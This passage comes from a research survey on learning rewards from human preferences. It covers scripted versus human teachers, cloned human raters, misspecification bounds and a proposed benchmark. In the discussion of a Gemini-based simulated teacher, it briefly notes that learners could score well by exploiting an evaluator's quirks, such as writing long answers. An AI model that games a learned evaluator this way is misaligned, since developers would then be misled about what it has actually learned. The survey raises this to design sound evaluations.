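R is a clip's total estimated reward. If clip A's total is 2 points higher than clip B's, the model predicts that the teacher will choose A 88% of the time.

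A benchmark task, such as making a simulated robot walk, comes with its own reward function. The researchers hide it from the learner and write a script that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the higher total. Lee and colleagues considered such a perfect teacher unrealistic, so the script in B-Pref can also make several kinds of error. For each pair of clips it follows four steps:

1. If both totals are below a threshold, it skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behavior.
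2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the probability given below.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

The probability in the third step is

P(A over B) = exp(β · R_γ(A)) / [exp(β · R_γ(A)) + exp(β · R_γ(B))]

where, for a clip of H steps, R_γ = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t. The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost always picks the higher total. The discount γ makes the teacher short-sighted when it is below 1, because earlier moments in the clip then count for less. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

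B-Pref includes the perfect teacher and five others that each differ from it in one way. The random teacher has β = 1, the short-sighted one has γ = 0.9, and the mistaken one has ε = 0.1. Of the other two, one skips questions and the other declares ties.

Suppose a robot walks well at the start of clip A and then stumbles, while in clip B it starts badly and recovers.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Plain total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
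|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.52 |
| Clip B | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.70 |

The perfect teacher picks A. The random teacher picks A 55% of the time, because the plain totals differ by only 0.2. The short-sighted teacher picks B every time. Asking the random teacher about many similar pairs would eventually show that A is slightly better, but more answers from the short-sighted teacher would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

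The random teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise its chance of picking A from 55% to 88%, so β = 1 can produce different error rates in different tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers, which can give wrong answers. Letting teachers skip questions or declare ties did little harm, and for the four-legged robot it was more useful than perfect answers to every question.

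Human error rates may be higher than the mistaken teacher's 10%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labelers at around 25%. If every question had a right answer and labelers erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 15% of the time to disagree that often.

### People and scripts judge by different rules

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) was an early comparison of human and scripted teachers. Agents learned to play seven Atari games from human or scripted choices between short clips. In most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were confusing.

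Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, judged three-second clips of simulated robots and compared their labels with those from a script that added up the task reward. The script's labels often differed from theirs in every group of tasks.

The clearest example comes from a maze in which a four-legged robot, called an ant, has to reach a goal. In one pair of clips, the script picked the ant closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, while the human teacher picked the other one. In another pair, the human teacher considered which way the ant was heading, and the script did not. The task reward is also zero except near the goal, so two clips recorded far from it have equal totals even when one ant is walking toward the goal and the other away from it.

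The labelers differed from the script because their written instructions set different rules, not because they made mistakes. The instructions told them to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer, and to mark down a walking robot for odd gaits, such as walking on one leg. B-Pref's settings for mistakes don't cover this kind of difference. A teacher that occasionally reverses its answers at random still picks the better clip most of the time, but a teacher with a different goal will lead the learner to a different reward, however many questions it answers.

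Kim and colleagues then trained agents on both sets of labels using three reward models. The simplest scores each moment separately, the second has a memory of earlier moments, and their own model, a transformer, also learns which moments matter most. The table gives average scores.

| Tasks | Teacher | Simple model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
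| Maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The two older models did better with the script in all three groups. In hopping and walking, a developer who tested only with the script would have chosen the model with memory, which scored almost 13 points lower than the transformer when both had human teachers. Kim and colleagues conclude that scripted evaluations can be misleading and that the field needs a new benchmark.

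The evidence that the ranking changes is weaker than it looks in the table. The models rank in the same order with both teachers in the maze and robot-arm tasks. In hopping and walking, the order changes because of one of the four datasets, where scores had a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 40 points between training runs. Without that dataset, the transformer comes first with the script too. The researchers also did the labeling, and they knew the tasks well and had designed a model to detect the kinds of events their instructions emphasized.

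A bug also makes the maze scores a poor guide to which teacher or model is better. The recorded data assume a new random goal in each episode, but the simulator always uses the same one. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) left the maze out of their tests for this reason in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. When they corrected the bug, the scores of a standard method that learns from the true reward fell from 55–66 points to 2–15. The bug doesn't affect the example of the flipped ant.

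An and colleagues also compared human and scripted labels on other tasks. Two of their three methods scored about the same with both, but the third did much worse with scripted labels. The older models in *Preference Transformer* did better with scripted labels, so researchers can't correct scripted results by subtracting a fixed amount.

All these scores measure the benchmark's own reward, even for agents trained on human labels. If labelers prefer a steady robot to a fast one, an agent that learns their preference perfectly may score lower because it moves more slowly. A lower score with human labels can therefore mean that the labels were noisy, that the method handled them badly, or that the labelers wanted something the benchmark doesn't reward.

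### When the difference is small

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. Across seven datasets, its method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The method needs only ten labeled pairs of clips. It uses a video model to find similar clips among thousands of unlabeled pairs and gives those pairs matching labels.

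| Dataset | Script | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |

The two walking datasets account for the entire drop. In the other five, the method did very slightly better on average with people than with scripted teachers. Four people who don't work in robotics labeled the four robot-arm tasks, while the hopping and walking labels came from *Preference Transformer*, which used experts. Because the largest drop occurred with expert labels, it again suggests a difference in what people wanted rather than carelessness.

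The fall from 108.1 to 90.8 is worse than it looks, because Luu and colleagues also trained agents on the same data with every reward set to zero, and these scored 100.7. The data already contain so much good walking that copying it is nearly enough to score well. On this benchmark, agents trained with human labels scored about 10 points lower than agents given no reward information.

The comparison also leaves out a dataset on which scripted labels had failed. Luu and colleagues used human labels for one hopping dataset even in their main experiments, because scripted labels didn't work with any of the baseline methods, however many labels they provided. Yet Kim and colleagues had used scripted labels for the same dataset to train agents that scored between 63 and 94. Whether scripted labels work can evidently depend on details of the training method.

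### Fifty people for every pair of clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run, collecting labels in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The table shows each agent's score as a fraction of the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

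| Stage | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of questions | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Until the last round of questions | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

For most of the questioning, human and scripted teachers produced almost equally good agents. But when both judged the same clips from the first round, the agents trained on human labels scored higher in all three tasks, for example 0.87 against 0.69 for walking. After the last round, the agents trained on scripted labels scored higher. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can easily see which of two flailing robots is closer to walking, but struggle to compare two that both walk fairly well.

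Random mistakes probably don't explain the late difference. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of 50 people will be right more than 99% of the time. That leaves pairs that nearly everyone finds hard or judges by a different standard from the reward function. For instance, the agent that people taught to "walk" ended up running, with both feet leaving the ground.

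Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripts are justified for developing methods, but that the scores don't carry over directly to people. Their study used only one learning method, so it doesn't show whether scripts rank methods in the right order.

People may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. Someone who thinks a leaning robot will catch itself will rate the clip higher than someone who expects it to fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. A script that adds up the reward within a clip doesn't account for the effect of these beliefs.

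### Making the script's mistakes more lifelike

Scripted teachers remain common in 2026. Luu and colleagues used them for nearly all their main results. The script in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) compares single actions by how much reward would follow if the agent played perfectly afterwards. A person could answer this way only if they knew the best possible play.

Other researchers are trying to make scripts more realistic. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) bases its scripted labels on earlier events that the current state doesn't reveal, since a person watching a clip remembers them. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, change where the errors fall. B-Pref's mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on an easy pair and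 a hard one. In their version, the chance of an error, N, depends on the two clips:

P(teacher picks A) = P(A is better) · (1 − N) + P(B is better) · N

In one version, N is higher when the clips are similar. In another, N depends on how forcefully the robot moves its joints, which can make a clip look unstable. In a third, the errors fall on the pairs of clips whose rewards the learner estimates to be closest.

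They tested these teachers with RIME, a method designed to detect and correct wrong labels. The table gives final scores when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 |
| On pairs the learner is least sure about | 498 | 182 |

The pattern of errors mattered a great deal, but its effect depended on the task. With the cheetah, errors on the learner's least certain pairs did far more damage than random errors, while with the walker they did less. These are averages of five runs that varied widely. RIME wasn't consistently the best method, even though the three alternatives had no special protection against wrong labels.

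A teacher's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which accept both images and text, as teachers in a pole-balancing task. The smallest model mislabeled 45.8% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The agent it taught still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent whose labels contained the same share of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. For the same reason, frequent disagreement between people and a script matters less if it mostly concerns clips of similar quality.

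Some of these errors are more plausible than others for a human teacher. A tired labeler may well confuse two similar clips. But a person can't see the learner's estimated rewards, so the third version is better understood as a stress test than as a model of a human teacher. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make these errors to future user studies.

Making the errors more realistic also doesn't help when people have different goals. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scripting 30 users with different preferences. For a hopping robot, each user gives different weights to saving energy, keeping a stable posture and moving regularly. The researchers then add B-Pref's errors, which change 16% or 28% of the labels. A scripted user who cares about posture could object to a robot that has fallen over, but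 only because the researchers thought to include posture. The researchers also leave tests with real people for later.

### What researchers gain from a known reward

Because researchers know the reward function behind a scripted teacher's answers, B-Pref can divide the score of an agent trained on preferences by the score of one trained on the true reward. If the first scores 60 and the second 100, learning from preferences has lowered the score by 40%. If both score 20, the low scores are probably due to the task or the training algorithm rather than the teacher's answers.

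A scripted teacher also lets researchers check a method's intermediate steps. Luu and colleagues found that about 99% of the labels their method generated matched the script's answers for one walking dataset, but only 67% did for the sweeping task. The same check with human teachers would have required a human answer for every pair they checked.

Finally, researchers can vary one kind of error while keeping everything else the same. They can raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 20%, or make the teacher short-sighted but otherwise perfect, then repeat the experiment exactly. Human teachers can't control their errors this precisely. Such tests can help identify why a method fails with people.

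These advantages apply to questions about the method, such as whether it can recover a given goal from imperfect answers. However, testing whether people's answers express the benchmark's goal requires human data, either as labels for a final check or to train a teacher that replaces the scripted one.

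## Whether a human teacher can be cloned

A teacher is harder to clone than a game partner because a teacher acts on a goal that the learner can't see. Everyone in an Overcooked kitchen wants to serve soup, so a clone can predict a player's moves from the situation alone, π(a | s). A teacher's moves also depend on the goal θ, so the clone has to predict π(a | s, θ). Without θ, it mixes everyone's goals. If half the recorded people were building a tower and half a wall, the clone would place some blocks for each, and no learner could tell which one to help with.

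The recordings must therefore include each person's goal, which researchers can't observe directly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people doesn't solve the problem, because interpreting their answers also requires assumptions about their biases. The practical alternative is to assign the goals, so that researchers can give θ to the clone and later check whether the learner recovered it. The scripted teacher used by Lee and colleagues also allows this check.

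The clone also has to copy how people act when they have goals other than the current one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot can infer from one action depends on the person's entire policy. Suppose that people building a wall place the next block sideways 80% of the time, and people building a tower do so 20% of the time. A learner that knows these rates and initially considers both goals equally likely is 80% sure of the wall after one sideways block. If a clone copies the wall builders perfectly but places blocks sideways 60% of the time when building a tower, a learner that knows the clone's rates is only 57% sure after one sideways block and needs about five to reach 80%. Every learner would look slow in this test, even in games where the goal is a wall and the clone makes no errors.

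### Assigned houses in Minecraft

The fullest example of a goal-conditioned human model comes from Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a block-building video game. They treat the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer the house plan from what the person builds while helping to build it. The site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 20,000 possible actions and around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An action earns a point if it brings the site one step closer to the plan and loses a point if it does the reverse.

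For the recordings, five people built assigned houses, which they saw as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. They played 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player who helped without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other but had no other way to communicate.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder, all of which receive the blueprint. Two learned to build houses for reward without human data, one with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and the other with AlphaZero, which adds search. Three are clones, trained on the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three are the same clones with piKL, the method that adds search to a clone while keeping it close to human play. The table gives each model's cross-entropy loss in predicting people's actions (lower is better) and how much of a house it built alone.

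| Human model | Loss, solo games | Loss, assisted games | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
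| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The two models without human data build far too fast and predict people's actions very badly. The PPO model's loss was higher than 9.9, the loss from spreading probability evenly over 20,000 actions. It often gave nearly all the probability to an action that the person didn't take. The clones predict best but build too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to small errors that accumulate. The piKL models are slightly less accurate than the clones but build at close to human speed.

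That match in speed is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the researchers tuned for it. A setting that kept piKL closer to the clone gave a lower loss (1.91 in solo games) but built only 65% of the house in ten minutes, while one that gave more weight to reward built 82% with a loss of 2.28. They chose the setting in between partly because its speed was close to people's. The match also doesn't show how the model responds to help. piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it never leaves a job for the assistant on purpose.

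The clone trained on all the games receives its own previous action as an input. Without this input, it predicted actions in solo games less well (its loss rose from 1.89 to 2.40) but built slightly more in ten minutes (44% instead of 41%).

### From eight human models to one assistant

A human model in this game is useful if it leads to assistants that help people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then tested it for 100 games with each of the other models. Most assistants reduced the number of blocks the human model had to place or break, without leaving the house less complete. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two models that used no human data did worst. The clone trained on all the games predicted human actions best, but it was not the best training partner.

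These cross-tests have a built-in bias, however. Six of the eight models come from the same 18 games, so an assistant trained with one of them is tested mostly with models based on the same data. The researchers tested only one of the eight assistants with people, the one trained with the piKL model based on all the games, so the study can't confirm whether the cross-tests picked the right human model.

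They then compared the chosen assistant with two that learned by imitation. One predicts the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint and acts when it is confident, like code autocomplete. The other starts from the same network and then learns to copy the human assistant in the recordings. The table shows averages over games with the piKL model as the builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
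|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

All the houses were new to the assistants, but the winning assistant had trained with the same piKL model that served as the builder in the test. Some of its lead could therefore come from adapting to that model's particular behavior, and only a test with other builders could rule this out.

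In one such test, sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the assistant that copies a human, with the assistant trained in the assistance game, and with an expert human. The order varied between participants because people get faster at building a house they have built before, and participants did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, the game-trained assistant's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the game-trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Several were impressed that this assistant removed other misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two like them.

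The piKL model thus ranked the two assistants correctly. A much cruder human model would probably have done so too, since there were only two to rank and the gap was 26% to 3%. The result is stronger evidence about training, because an assistant that learned from a model of five people helped 16 others in houses it had never seen.

Builders are also a fairly easy kind of teacher to clone. The clone trained on solo games predicted people almost as well when they had help (a loss of 2.15) as when they worked alone (2.11), so the helper seems to have changed their behavior very little. A builder with a blueprint has much the same work to do with or without a helper, whereas someone who rates a learner's behavior has to respond to the learner.

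### Ratings depend on the learner

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, cloned people who give ratings. In their system, a trainer watches an agent play and moves a mouse up and down a scale to rate it continuously. A network receives the situation and the agent's action, and learns to predict the rating f by minimizing the squared error between its prediction and the trainer's rating:

f̂ = Ĥ(s, a)

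Fifty people each trained agents in three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. After the person had rated the agent for ten minutes, a network trained to imitate those ratings took over for another ten. The agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

The network was built to continue one person's training of one agent. It can be fairly crude for this purpose, because the agent it rates still behaves much like the one the person was just watching, and the game's own reward also guides the training. A benchmark would use the same network to rate unfamiliar agents, including some that play much better or much worse. Zhang, Ji and colleagues inspected examples of its ratings in games it wasn't trained on, but this can't show whether it would rank several learners as its trainer would.

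The formula assumes that a person always gives the same rating to the same action in the same situation, however well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had already found that people don't do this. The researchers asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

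The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. On the first two walks, a "bad" dog went straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. All the trainers therefore rated the same first step on that walk, but after seeing different behavior on the first two.

| Earlier behavior | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
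|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings after bad behavior differed significantly from those in both other groups (p < 0.01). People praised the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A network that sees only the situation and the action has to give all three dogs the same rating. With equal amounts of data from each group, the rating that minimizes squared error is the average of the three means, −6.4. The clone would therefore punish a dog that had behaved badly for the same detour that people praised.

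MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's ratings resemble the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the first, the second has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the learner switches to the third, the second has an advantage of about −5. The formula reproduces the change of sign between the bad and good dogs. It fits the alright dog less well, because a dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it the lowest ratings. They may have been punishing it for not improving, which is a good reason to learn the pattern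 from recordings instead of scripting it.

A cloned rater therefore needs the learner's recent behavior as input, along with the situation, the action and the goal. It shouldn't receive the learner's internal probabilities, because people can't see those and have to judge from what the learner does.

Corrections to a robot also depend on the learner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put colored shapes into matching holes. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants could push the arm toward a different hole whenever they wanted. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed program.

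People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and to give the competent robot unnecessary ones (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and interfere too often with the incompetent one. Many learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. A clone trained only on recordings of people teaching a competent robot would make that assumption look safer than it is, because it would keep correcting a poor learner that real people would have partly given up on.

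### When a small modeling error matters

Most reward learners use a model of their teacher to find the goal that makes the teacher's recorded actions most probable. People never behave exactly as the model describes, so a learner can infer the wrong goal even with plenty of data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far the inferred goal can be from the true one when the model is only slightly wrong.

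In the worst case, a learner can be badly wrong about a person's goal even when the model of that person's behavior is almost exact. This has been proved for tasks with continuous actions. For any recordings and any model, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every goal, but whose goal the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two goals.

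The proof constructs a person who overvalues tiny ranges of actions around the recorded ones. For example, suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and those with θ near 1 prefer high numbers while those with θ near 0 prefer low ones. This person's θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a very narrow range of numbers ending at 1. The only recorded choice is 1, so the learner wrongly infers that θ is close to 1. The KL divergence between person and model is still almost zero because the range is so narrow. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since nothing makes real biases line up with the recorded actions.

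They also proved a more encouraging result, which requires that behavior be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that for each action, a graph of its log-probability against θ has a single peak and curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually reaches. Error here means the error added by using the wrong model, compared with what the learner would have inferred from the same data with the right one.

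With plenty of data, the learner infers the goal with the lowest loss. As in cloning, its loss at the true goal is an unavoidable part plus the KL divergence. The loss at the inferred goal can't be less than the unavoidable part, so it is lower than the loss at the true goal by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, the loss at a distance d from its lowest point is at least (c/2)d² higher than at that point. So if d is the distance between the true and inferred goals, (c/2)d² can't exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

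With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.05, the bound on the squared error is 2 / 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2. In one of the experiments by Hong and colleagues, θ is the position of a landing pad on a scale from 0 to 1, so this bound allows a typical error of 0.45, almost half the width of the screen. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the divergence would have to fall to 0.0025. Overestimating the share of left turns in the onion example (90% instead of 70%) gave a divergence of 0.154. Actual errors can be far below the bound, but the guarantee is useful only when the learner's model is very good or c is large.

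The value of c reflects how strongly behavior depends on the goal. If people with different goals act alike, as they do when walking across a building site, the curve is flat and c is zero. Some sensible behavior also breaks the condition because its curve has two peaks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

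Their experiments were more favorable than the worst case. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Many of them failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on all ten people's games and used it as the demonstrator, which sets a small precedent for a learned teacher. They gave the learner a series of models of this demonstrator, ranging from a near-perfect player to the clone itself. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position, and small modeling errors never caused very large errors in that estimate. But the clone stood in for people throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens where the clone plays differently from them.

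Other researchers are less optimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude from a general mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a person with systematic biases as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behavior and relying on the learner's initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise.

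Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make a person's goal easier to infer, provided the learner models those biases correctly. In their driving example, a driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the mistake reveals the preference. Improving a cloned teacher with search or reinforcement learning may therefore remove human errors that carry information about the goal, which could make the test harder than learning from people.

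A benchmark has to rank learners in the same order as tests with people would. The bound of Hong and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because it applies only to each learner's error. Two learners with squared errors of 0.05 and 0.10 are both well within a bound of 0.2, but they could easily swap ranks when a clone replaces the person. The average in the bound also leaves out any new situations that an interactive learner leads the clone into.

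### A proposed benchmark

At least one research group already uses a learned teacher to compare learning methods. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of training a language model from people's choices between two responses. Their simulated person is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores each response, converts the two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and uses that probability to choose one at random. The best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method trained on 200,000.

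The teacher is a much larger model than the nine-billion-parameter learners. Asghari and colleagues hope this makes its choices too complex for the learners to imitate easily, as people's choices may be. They also reserve 1,000 prompts for the final evaluation. But the same simulated person supplies the training feedback and decides the final score. If it overrates long answers, for example, a method that quickly learns to write long answers will score higher than the others. Nobody assigned a goal, so no independent standard would expose the error.

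The Minecraft game comes closer to what a reward-learning benchmark needs. It has assigned goals, separate houses for training and testing, and a study with people, but it lacks recordings with a range of learners and a test model built from different people's data. The design proposed below combines elements of the studies in this section, none of which carries it out in full.

Each participant receives a goal that a program can score, and a bonus that depends on how well the learner eventually achieves it. The goal might be a house, a preferred style of driving, or a set of software tests, which Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for coding assistants. Because the final score comes from this goal, not from the clone's evaluation, an error in the clone can hurt a learner, but exploiting the error won't count as success. Each learner should also pursue the inferred goal in a few new environments,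 because Hong and colleagues warn that a small error in a reward function can matter much more under different conditions.

People may misread or forget a goal assigned to them, and they have less reason to care about it than about one of their own. A blueprint also specifies every detail, whereas someone building their own house may change their mind halfway through. With assigned goals, the benchmark would measure how well learners recover a clear goal from human behavior, but not how well they help people who don't yet know what they want.

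Each participant teaches at least two learners of different ability, in random order. The recordings include what the learner did before each piece of feedback. The learners should include an untrained one, a half-trained one and a good one, since people treat these differently. One further learner should appear only in the recordings reserved for checking the clones. If a clone can't predict how people respond to that learner, it probably can't be trusted with the new methods the benchmark is supposed to test.

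**Splits by person and by goal.** Suppose the researchers can recruit 80 people and have 40 goals. It is tempting to let everyone teach a bit of everything and divide the data later. But if they then split both people and goals in half, only a quarter of the recordings pair a training person with a training goal, and another quarter pair a test person with a test goal. The other half mixes the two and has to be thrown away. It is better to form the groups first:

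| Group | People | Goals | Use of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 16 | Public teacher, for developing methods |
| B | 32 | 16 others | Hidden teacher, for the test |
| C | 16 | 8 others | Checking both teachers' predictions |

Giving all the groups two or three extra goals in common would show whether the groups themselves teach differently. Within each group, the researchers should fit a separate teaching style for each person, or let the model infer one, so that the clone doesn't average 32 people into one teacher.

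Before release, the researchers can use group C's recordings to run some inexpensive tests of each clone. They can give it the wrong goal, which should make its predictions clearly worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the clone isn't using the goal. They can also repeat the dog experiment by showing the clone the same action after good, middling and bad behavior, and comparing its ratings with people's. They should also fit a scripted teacher's error settings to the same data, because a learned teacher isn't worth the expense if it predicts new people no better than the script does.

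A reward learner has to learn from the teacher it is tested with, so the organisers can't just play a few games with a finished agent, as in the Hanabi challenge. They can still use similar safeguards by hosting a hidden test teacher on a server, limiting each entry to a fixed number of questions (say 1,000), and allowing one run per registered method. The question limit is realistic, since few people would answer many more. Ideally, the hidden teacher would use a different kind of model from the public one, so that the two are less likely to share faults.

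As a final check, the learners that did best with the hidden teacher, and a few that did worse, should learn from people who took no part in the recordings. These people receive goals from the same list, so the scores are directly comparable. The check should include learners with similar scores, because a large gap between learners is easy to reproduce. It should also include the method that practised most with the public teacher, since it has had the most opportunity to learn habits that work only with clones.

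Researchers often skip this last step. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with anyone but their authors. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls tests with real feedback essential, because results with simulated and human teachers can differ. But in the 2026 paper's study, the method performed almost the same with ratings from eight people as with simulated ones, even though the people often gave different ratings to behavior that the task's reward function scored about equally. If new people and the hidden teacher repeatedly agreed on the order of the learners, developers could run the human check less often. If they disagreed, the organisers could use the new recordings to train a replacement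 for the hidden teacher.
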